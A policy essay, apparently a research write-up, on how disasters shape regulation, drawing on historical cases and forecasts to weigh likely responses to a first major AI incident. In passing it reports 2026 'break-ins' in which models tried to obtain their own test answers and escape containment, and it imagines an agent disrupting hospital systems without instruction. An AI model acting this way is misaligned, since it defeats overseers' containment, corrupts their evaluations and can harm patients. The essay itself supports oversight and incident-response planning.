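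*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, draws on later studies to argue that single events seldom open a policy window, and that windows tend to open after repeated experience of the same problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did break a long deadlock in Congress, which passed an oil-pollution law the following year. School shootings get just as much attention but rarely lead to laws, because rival groups fill the debate with competing explanations. The paper also warns that a new law doesn't show that anyone has learned anything, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

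Birkland's definition helps explain two of the odder cases in the table. Car crashes were too common and scattered to be focusing events, and the chatbot deaths became public only through lawsuits.

Other researchers worry more about how good the laws are. *Oversight in Hindsight* (Coglianese and Carrigan, 2012) argues that after a disaster, people blame regulation first and then change it too quickly. According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, Coglianese and Carrigan point out that a disaster can happen even when the rules are working as intended, because only a ban removes all risk. Suppose a country accepts one serious oil spill every 50 years, on average, in order to have oil. It would have an 18% chance of at least one spill in any decade, so a spill would not by itself show that the rules were too weak.

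Sometimes existing protections were too weak. After Hurricane Katrina, investigators found that engineers had designed New Orleans's levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the worst ones (Bennear, 2017, *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*). Even then, we would need to know what stronger levees would have cost before calling the original decision a mistake.

Bennear's chapter is part of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a book of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The book reports that responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stricter standards, new disclosure rules and reorganised agencies. Counting only whether a law passed would treat all of these as the same.

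### Laws made in haste

The best-known argument that crises produce bad laws is about finance and comes from Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) argues that legislators who want to be re-elected have to be seen doing something, so they act before anyone understands what went wrong. They need a bill they can pass quickly, and the ones available usually contain ideas developed for a different problem. The resulting law is hard to undo. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required companies to have auditors check their internal controls, and took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms.

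Her remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. She would set the date five or six years ahead, when people should know more about both the crisis and the law's effects. Because legislators might renew a law without reviewing it, she would also write the criteria for judging the law into its text and give the review to a funded panel of outside experts. If congressional committees did not act on the panel's recommendation in time, the recommendation would go to a vote automatically.

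John Coffee, another law professor, objected that the financial industry would dominate these reviews, and that regulators correct the worst flaws in a law anyway. Romano replied that public hearings are harder to dominate than an agency's technical rulemaking, and that fixing the audit requirement had taken an act of Congress. She is right that the audit requirement was not fixed quickly, but her evidence that sunset reviews work is limited, as she admits. It comes mostly from qualitative studies of American states, 35 of which adopted such reviews in the late 1970s. The reviews led states to close some agencies, though no major ones, and improved how others worked.

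Commercial spaceflight gives some reason to doubt sunset clauses. The FAA's learning period has an expiry date, and Congress has extended it eight times. The learning period limits regulation rather than imposing it, but the extensions show how easily renewal can become routine. A sunset clause would also be risky for a rule like the one on train brakes, because a successful rule prevents the accidents that would remind legislators why they need it.

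In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) later tested part of her theory on 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted ten of them as crisis laws because Congress passed them during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. In her first test, the crisis laws were bunched together in time, but her definition almost guaranteed that. In her second, more informative test, the odds of an important banking law were nearly four times as high in crisis years as in other years (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 11).

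Crises therefore probably speed up banking laws, but 15 of the 25 came at other times. Peter Conti-Brown and Michael Ohlrogge's *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022) used a different measure of a law's importance, based on citations. It found that the crisis theory fits laws on stocks and bonds well but banking laws much less well.

Romano also found that crisis laws contained more regulation than others, although one of the three crises had much less effect. She says this doesn't make the laws bad policy. Showing that haste makes laws worse would require comparing the costs and benefits of hasty laws with those of slower ones, which nobody has done for the technologies in the table.

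### Which explanations fit the cases?

An accident is more likely to lead to law when its cause is clear, but it also matters who or what people blame. Everybody knew a car had killed Henry Bliss, but national safety rules for cars came only after people began to blame manufacturers instead of drivers. In the antitoxin, elixir, thalidomide and gene-therapy cases, people blamed those who made or ran the treatment, and the government acted within a year each time. But blaming the maker was not enough to lead to a law on American factory robots or commercial spaceflight. A clear cause is not always necessary either, since several states passed chatbot laws while the cause of the deaths was still in dispute.

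Powerful victims seem to have made no difference. Huskisson had been a cabinet minister, but after his death Parliament still took ten years to create even a weak inspectorate. Laws have more often followed the deaths of children, since many of the victims in the three medical cases that led to law fastest were children or babies. But Congress has not acted on the chatbot deaths, and the state laws mainly protect minors even though many of the dead were adults. Sympathy for victims may affect whom a law protects more than whether it passes.

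Dread is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody measured it before the 1970s. If we guess that people in 1830 dreaded boiler explosions, which killed dozens at a time without warning, then the 22 years steamboats went without a law are evidence against the explanation. If we infer dread from how strongly people reacted, the explanation becomes circular. The low dread ratings for cars match the long delay before they were regulated. Nuclear power got new rules quickly, but it also had a regulator, so dread may have contributed more to the later closures of reactors than to how quickly the rules came.

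A ready proposal best explains why some disasters led to laws within months. The elixir, thalidomide, the *Moselle*, Armagh and the Maryland air collision all increased support for work that somebody had already done. But steamboat bills failed after the explosions of 1824 and 1830. Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills, so a historian who looks for an earlier proposal will usually find one. Proposals that never became law are much less likely to appear in the histories.

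Industry support may take the place of a disaster. With that support, Congress passed the aircraft law of 1926 after an accident that had little to do with civil flying, and passed the antitoxin law without a ready bill. Where companies resisted, the drug law of 1938 passed only after a mass poisoning, and a scandal at General Motors helped pass the car-safety law of 1966. Most spaceflight companies want to delay regulation, and one death in a test flight did not overcome their resistance. This explanation accounts for more of the exceptions than the others do, but it was drawn from these same cases, so they can't be used to test it.

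### Three tests at international scale

Treaties are a harder test, because no government can force another to sign. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. By the end of September, countries had adopted two conventions. One requires a country to tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help.

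Chernobyl resembles the fast national cases in several ways. The fallout had crossed borders and its source was obvious. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had staff who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident.

But the conventions dealt with the secrecy and did nothing to make another explosion less likely. Countries did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. It is also easy for countries to promise to warn their neighbours. After the Fukushima accident, the agency's members agreed only on a voluntary action plan.

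The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists had warned about CFCs in 1974. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed on the protocol 28 months later. Countries have since phased out about 98% of these substances compared with 1990.

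The ozone hole was a warning, though no identifiable person had died from it. Governments had begun to act years before scientists reported it. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and countries had signed a framework treaty two months before the report. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to profit from substitutes and came to support international limits.

People disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the treaty. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, argued that it had little influence on the talks because scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused it. The strongest evidence arrived just after countries had signed. If he was right, countries agreed mainly because of earlier science and industry's change in position, and didn't need clear evidence of what caused the hole. The hole probably still made the treaty easier for politicians to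 defend at home, and it helped them tighten the limits later.

Covid-19 killed millions of people and should have been the strongest warning shot of the three, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it fit Birkland's definition poorly. It was rare and harmful, but it spread over months and affected the whole world, and officials knew about it before the public did.

They also counted how often the Congressional Record and the New York Times mentioned new diseases in each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared the counts with the number of cases. About 1.7 million more Covid-19 cases in a quarter were associated with at least 70% more mentions in Congress. For bird flu, eight more human cases were associated with about a third more mentions. Bird flu is a good example of signal value, since members of Congress were worried about what it might become. The Covid-19 estimate rests on only nine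 months of data, but the contrast is far too large for the short period to explain.

Congress passed 11 laws on Covid-19 between March and August 2020. They paid for tests, treatment and economic relief, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. Putting prevention first in the middle of an emergency would have been odd. In December 2022 Congress passed some preparedness measures and created a White House office for pandemics, but these were small compared with the relief spending.

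In 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one. It has no means of enforcement, the United States did not take part, and countries left how to share pathogen samples for later talks. The WHO had existed for over 70 years when the Covid-19 pandemic began, so having an established institution was not enough. Governments still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which makes it harder to agree on how to prevent the next pandemic. They would also have had to share scarce vaccines, a much greater sacrifice than sharing a warning.

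### How selection distorts the cases

All these comparisons depend on accidents that people remember, often because a law followed. Suppose 100 new technologies each kill someone, and ten of the deaths lead to a law within a year. If historians write about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, a reader of their histories will find 17 cases. Nearly half of those will have led to a law within a year, when the true share was one in ten.

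Selection can also favor cases where the law came slowly. American cars are a famous case partly because the law took so long, and a writer who wants to show that governments are slow is likely to include them. We don't know which kind of selection is stronger in the table, so we can't infer much from the share of cases with fast laws.

The cases aren't independent either. Fourteen of the 18 are American, and the FDA was the regulator in four. Some earlier cases also shaped the regulators in later ones. The law that Congress passed after the elixir poisonings gave Frances Kelsey the power to hold back thalidomide, and the FAA, which regulated the 737 MAX, was created in response to the air collisions of the 1950s. These cases therefore aren't fully separate evidence that agencies act quickly.

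Writers also choose the "first" death after they know what followed. Starting with David Brook lengthens the lag for British railways from ten years to 19, and starting with Joshua Brown lengthens the lag for automated driving from three years to five. Using the first widely known death is reasonable, but a death may be widely known today only because of what happened afterwards.

Often the death didn't lead to the law, though a lag between the two suggests that it did. A parliamentary inquiry came before the first railway inspectors, and an investigation of drug prices produced most of the 1962 drug bill. Some laws will also follow accidents by coincidence. If a country passed a safety law for an industry about once every ten years regardless of accidents, a law would still follow roughly one accident in ten within a year.

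### What an unbiased sample would need

A better study would start from a list of technologies that somebody compiled without knowing which ones governments would regulate. One candidate is the injury data, sorted by product, that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has collected from hospital emergency departments since the 1970s. It would include many products whose first deaths did not lead to regulation, but it would leave out aircraft, medicines and most industrial machines. Patent records from a single decade could fill some of those gaps.

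Researchers would then search newspapers for the first reported death from each technology, using a rule fixed beforehand. They would record who took the blame, whether a bill existed and what the industry wanted, ideally without knowing whether a law followed. A technology that still had no law would stay in the sample, with its lag recorded as "at least 30 years", for instance. Statisticians have standard methods for such data, developed to handle patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends.

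The study would also need data on how often such laws pass without a prior accident. Comparing countries would help, because an accident in one country can be minor foreign news in another that uses the same technology.

A partial model comes from finance. According to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, one analysis tracked corporate scandals and regulation in many countries over 200 years instead of picking out famous scandals. It found that scandals tend to come before new regulation, as expected, but also that new regulation tends to come before further scandals. A collection of famous cases would probably have missed the second result, because each story usually ends when the law passes.

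The sample would have to include many more accidents than the table does. If half of accidents led to a law within two years when a proposal was ready, and a quarter did when none was, researchers would need nearly 60 accidents with a ready proposal and nearly 60 without one to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need more to separate the effect of a ready proposal from the effects of blame, dread and industry support.

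## Would a first major AI incident bring proportionate, excessive, misdirected or inadequate rules?

Nobody is likely to assemble such a sample before the first major AI incident, meaning one that kills several people or does billions of dollars of damage. Writers on AI risk have therefore relied on a handful of famous cases to argue about the likely response. They even disagree about whether governments will act without an incident.

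### Too little, too late

The gloomiest argument comes from people who want to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In 2026 they published eight criteria on LessWrong that an event would have to meet before it led to effective action:

- likely: the event could plausibly happen;
- timely: it happens while people can still prevent something worse;
- visceral: it makes a strong impression;
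- sudden: the harm comes quickly, so people don't get used to it;
- unexpected: it surprises people enough to change their minds;
- attribution: people believe AI caused it, whether or not it did;
- backlash: it turns people against AI development instead of making them want more;
- response availability: somebody influential has a workable policy ready.

They left the last criterion aside and applied the others to AI-caused pandemics, several military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Each scenario had trouble meeting at least one criterion. For example, people might never learn that AI had helped to cause a pandemic, and generals who saw AI win battles would want more of it. They concluded that quite possibly no warning shot will get an appropriate response.

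Almost any list of eight requirements would make failure look likely. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all eight only 17% of the time. Past laws have passed without meeting every requirement on this list. The American car-safety law of 1966 followed no sudden event, and the Armagh collision was hardly unexpected after Abergele, yet Parliament acted in 79 days. The criteria also equate success with a backlash against AI development itself. If a government found the fault behind an accident and made every company fix it, its response would be proportionate but would not meet the criteria.

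Sceptics add that people get used to small failures. Each one does little harm and looks a bit silly, the company patches it, and the next one gets less attention. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the early failures may all look harmless, because an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

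Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that the world had met the existing signs with a collective shrug. But the share of Americans who called AI a top priority kept rising as companies disclosed more of the 2026 break-ins, so people were not getting used to them. No binding limit on the companies had followed by early December, however, so the sceptics may have been wrong about public attention and still be right about the rules.

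Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that an accident mostly persuades people who already understood what it would mean. If an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment killed several thousand patients, one hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a bad software update, and lawyers would offer whatever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people would have moved on. The Therac-25 overdoses followed roughly this course, with far fewer victims.

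### Could governments act without a disaster?

Some AI-safety advocates think governments could act without a disaster to prompt them. They argue that in most of the historical cases, politicians could wait because the danger fell on other people. An AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, including politicians, so leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. The advocates' main example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

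Leaders who feel personally threatened by a technology may well act early, but they may act by racing to build it. The governments that first grasped the danger of the atomic bomb built it, partly because they feared that Germany would. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on terms. Their first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

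There is better support for the more modest claim that governments can regulate before anyone dies. Prussia set standards for antitoxin within months of it going on sale, countries agreed to the ozone treaty without any identifiable victims, and the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 without an AI disaster.

### Why some people expect an overreaction

People who expect little response often point to Covid-19. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a forum post, responds that a pandemic is a natural event involving dull institutional failures, while a reactor accident gives people an industry to blame. Three Mile Island may have killed nobody, but according to the post, activists then got American nuclear power regulated so heavily that new plants made no economic sense. Google and Facebook would be even easier targets than the nuclear industry, and AI also seems to have the qualities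 that make people dread a technology.

CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. But American reactor orders had all but stopped before Three Mile Island, so these figures can't show how much of the decline was a reaction to the accidents. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI warning shots* uses the accident as a case of minor damage leading to major regulation, but concedes that AI poses very different risks.

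A reader of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* commented that powerful people want AI badly enough to spend heavily on spinning the story and heading off regulation. The scale of investment in AI supports this view. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on their next systems. Tens of millions of Americans use ChatGPT every week. In these respects AI looks more like cars, which too many voters were already driving by the time anyone counted the deaths, than like nuclear power in 1979, when demand was weak and coal could supply the same electricity.

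A general retreat from AI after one incident therefore seems unlikely. A retreat from one product is much easier to imagine, because a city can ban robotaxis while leaving chatbots available.

Whether a strict rule would be excessive also depends on harm that hasn't happened yet. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026, in which the median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even a 1% chance implies at least 8 million expected deaths. A rule that removed a tenth of that risk would save an expected 800,000 lives. Someone who put the chance at one in ten million would expect the same rule to save eight. People with such different estimates would disagree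 about a moratorium however many people the first incident had killed.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator will ban or delay AI because of a risk estimate that gets the probability or severity badly wrong. An accident makes this more likely, since frightened people pay little attention to probability. But regulators can also underestimate the risk, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check either kind of estimate against.

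### Blaming the wrong thing

After the attacks of September 2001, organised by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that some officials had already wanted to remove that government and used the attacks as an excuse. They suggest that politicians might likewise use a minor disaster to ban work on superintelligence. Such a ban might be wise for other reasons, but it would be misdirected as a response to the disaster.

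They think the opposite abuse is at least as likely. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 shows how quickly alarm can speed up a technology. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed a large spending programme for science education.

A warning shot could also speed up a race between companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows that this happens in its model when each company thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Suppose a company puts the chance of disaster at 5% if it wins and 10% if its rival does. If a disaster would cost the company $100 billion, winning cuts its expected loss by $5 billion. If an accident then convinces the company that a disaster would cost $200 billion, winning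 cuts its expected loss by $10 billion. The rival makes the same calculation about its own AI, so both go faster.

Countries can reason the same way. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, describes senators disagreeing on 30 September over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. An incident involving a Chinese model, or Chinese users of an American one, would make that argument more prominent.

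The easiest scapegoat is usually a person. Companies could blame a user for giving an agent a careless instruction, much as prosecutors charged the operator of the Uber self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Even a well-aimed law may be narrow, because an accident in a hospital leads most naturally to rules about AI in hospitals. People worried about superintelligence would call such a law misdirected because it wouldn't regulate the training of larger models, but that criticism would be unfair if the hospital's own carelessness caused the deaths.

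### Accidents as material for engineers

Another view is that this argument overlooks the main use of accidents, which is to show engineers how a technology fails. Governments already want aircraft to be safe, and a crash lets investigators study in detail how one failed. AI accidents would likewise give engineers real failures to reproduce and fix, including some that nobody could have worked out in advance.

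Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can learn this way. They compare AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to probable wiring faults, made worse by pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven missions later sent to land on the moon succeeded. By contrast, when a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

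This objection is persuasive for only some failures. After the break-ins of 2026, companies could identify faults in their test environments and monitoring, much as NASA identified bad wiring, but they could explain far less about why a model had tried to find the answers to its own test. Engineers might therefore learn a lot about containing models without learning much about how to build models that don't try to break out. Learning from accidents also depends on the early ones being small.

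### What forecasters expect

Experts in the *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey most often expected a major incident to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Four other sources give probabilities for incidents of various sizes: the forecasting site Metaculus; the Manifold prediction market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*; *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of such questions; and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts.

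| Source and date | What counts | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | An AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | End of 2031 | 80% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The same with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | End of 2031 | 40% |
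| *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, October 2025 | Harm directly from AI's actions, with each death counting as $10 million | End of 2026, end of 2030 | 25%, 71% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable social harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

A billion dollars is a low threshold for damage from a software failure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, though AI was not involved. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that the Metaculus questions exclude disasters that people ordered and those due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI, so a crash like Uber's might not count, however many people it killed.

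The forecasts also contradict each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major incident, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplied by the 62% chance of an incident by 2050, that gives about 16% by 2031. Metaculus gave 40% by the same date, even though its forecast was for a much larger event with a narrower range of causes. Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% is for a single category of risk, but their definition includes harms that people could interpret very differently, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A major incident within five years is plausible enough to plan for, but none of these figures should be treated as precise.

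Fewer people have forecast the response. In the 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

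Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) is a forecasting question on whether the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. In early 2025 the 22 forecasters put the chance at 69%. That is a small group, and whoever settles the question in 2050 will have wide discretion over what counts as "insufficient".

### Four possible incidents

The criteria and historical cases are more useful for comparing particular incidents than for predicting the response to AI in general. The percentages below are rough judgements about the main national response within two years of a US incident.

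| Incident | Proportionate | Excessive | Misdirected | Inadequate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi crash with several deaths | 55% | 20% | 5% | 20% | Moderate |
| AI-assisted infrastructure outage | 30% | 5% | 25% | 40% | Low |
| Agent causing deaths without instruction | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% | Low |
| AI-assisted outbreak | 10% | 10% | 25% | 55% | Moderate |

If a driverless taxi hit people waiting at a bus stop and killed five of them, the crash would be sudden and visceral, and there would be no driver to blame. NHTSA can press for a recall, and California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after a crash in which nobody died. The most likely response is to take the company's cars off the road until it fixes the fault, which would be proportionate.

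A long ban on every company, however, could lead to as many deaths as the crash. Suppose robotaxis drive 500 million miles a year at a fifth of the human death rate. They would kill about 1.2 people a year, where human drivers would kill six over the same distance, so a one-year ban would lead to about five more deaths. Either way, lawmakers would probably learn nothing from the crash about chatbots or agents.

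**An infrastructure outage.** Hackers might use AI to help cut off a region's electricity for four days during a heatwave, killing dozens of people. The public would react strongly, but the attack would hardly be unexpected after years of warnings. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, long before they had capable AI. Investigators might struggle to show what difference AI had made, and the public would mostly blame the hackers or the country behind them.

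In 2021 a cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States. Within three weeks the government ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. After an AI-assisted attack, the obvious response would again be new security rules for utilities, along with more spending on AI for defence. That response could be proportionate if AI had made little difference to the attack. If AI had let amateurs do what once took a skilled team, the response would be inadequate unless the rules also covered the companies that supply the models. An outage caused by an AI system's own error would be simpler to regulate, because the utility's regulator could trace the error and ban the practice that caused it.

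**An agent acting without instruction.** An agent working on an unrelated task gets into a hospital group's network and disrupts systems that doctors rely on, and six patients die. This scenario is the closest to what the 2026 break-ins made people fear. Because people died, California's law would also require the developer to report it.

Tracing the incident to its cause would depend on records. The public could know the cause within days if the developer noticed and came forward, but otherwise the hospitals might spend months blaming their own equipment. Backlash would be strong, and proposals are ready in both Congress and California, so a binding national rule within two years is more likely than not. Whether that rule would suit the problem is harder to predict, and would depend on whether lawmakers concentrated on containment and monitoring or on shutdown powers.

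**An outbreak.** Someone uses AI to help cause an outbreak that kills thousands of people. Nothing on this list would be more frightening, but scientists might not be able to establish that the outbreak was deliberate. They still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. Proving that AI helped would be even harder. A company may not have kept the relevant conversations, and it would have reasons to hide them. If the person ran a freely downloadable model on their own computer, no company would have a record of them.

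Governments would spend first on treatment and vaccines, and researchers would use AI to develop them, which would weaken any backlash against AI. The most likely outcome is therefore an inadequate response, and the next most likely is that blame falls on a foreign country or laboratory. Public proof that a particular model had helped cause the outbreak would make strict rules much more likely, including some that slowed useful medical research.

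### Preparing for a better response

In three of these four incidents, the response depends heavily on how soon anyone can establish what AI did. American aviation separates investigation from punishment. The NTSB can demand evidence but can't write rules, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. After the 2026 break-ins, LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use their models internally.

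Liability alone would not be enough. Senator Josh Hawley's principle at the September hearing was "if you break it, you pay for it", as Liu reports. Ramakrishnan supports liability for negligence but warns that it discourages companies from looking for new dangers and disclosing them, because plaintiffs can use what they find. He suggests letting some victims reach a jury just by showing that a model did something that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it, which would make ignorance less useful as a defence. He still thinks the government or neutral experts must check, before anything goes wrong, how companies investigate risks.

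Drafting rules in advance would also help. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding how to respond before anyone knows which company or party an incident will embarrass. It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that much stronger regulation might be justified if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He didn't specify what evidence would be enough, so it is hard to hold him to that statement. A published draft could specify both the evidence and the rule that would follow.

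*What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025) goes further and argues that the rules should be in force before a backlash, to avoid a freeze like the one in nuclear power. But rules written in advance may not fit the incident, and politicians tend to use whatever is already available. Each draft could state which failure it addresses, and before voting on it, Congress could ask investigators whether it would have prevented the incident. A review date would matter most for the parts that Congress passed before the investigators had finished.

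Emergency powers need the most precise conditions for use. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down its model, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could also restrict a model. Restriction would often be the better choice if hospitals and banks depended on the model.

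Suppose a needless shutdown costs $200 million, and a shutdown in a real emergency prevents $20 billion in losses. Shutting the model down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%. But if officials acted at that threshold, 99 out of 100 shutdowns would be needless, and few of those officials would keep their jobs for long. A trigger agreed by Congress beforehand would give officials some protection, and a short time limit on each order would give some protection to the companies.

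*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report certain events whether or not they cause harm. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to explain why it was safe, and afterwards report any event that weakened one of those claims. For example, if it had claimed that its agents couldn't leave a closed network, it would have to report an agent that left, even if the agent then did nothing. The proposal would also need to cover internal testing, where the best-known break-ins of 2026 began.

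Such a report could start an investigation, while a shutdown would require a higher threshold. These thresholds can be specific. Under EU rules for banks, cited in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a computer failure that affects critical services can count as major if it meets two of several tests, such as affecting more than 100,000 customers or reaching two member states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that control of AI will slip away gradually and then suddenly. A gradual loss might never produce a single obvious incident, so triggers should also count repeated small breaches.

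Even a good trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. It recommends building abilities that would be useful in many crises instead of guessing which crisis will come. For AI, these might include preserving a company's records within hours, cutting a model off from the internet, and running a hospital for a week without the model.
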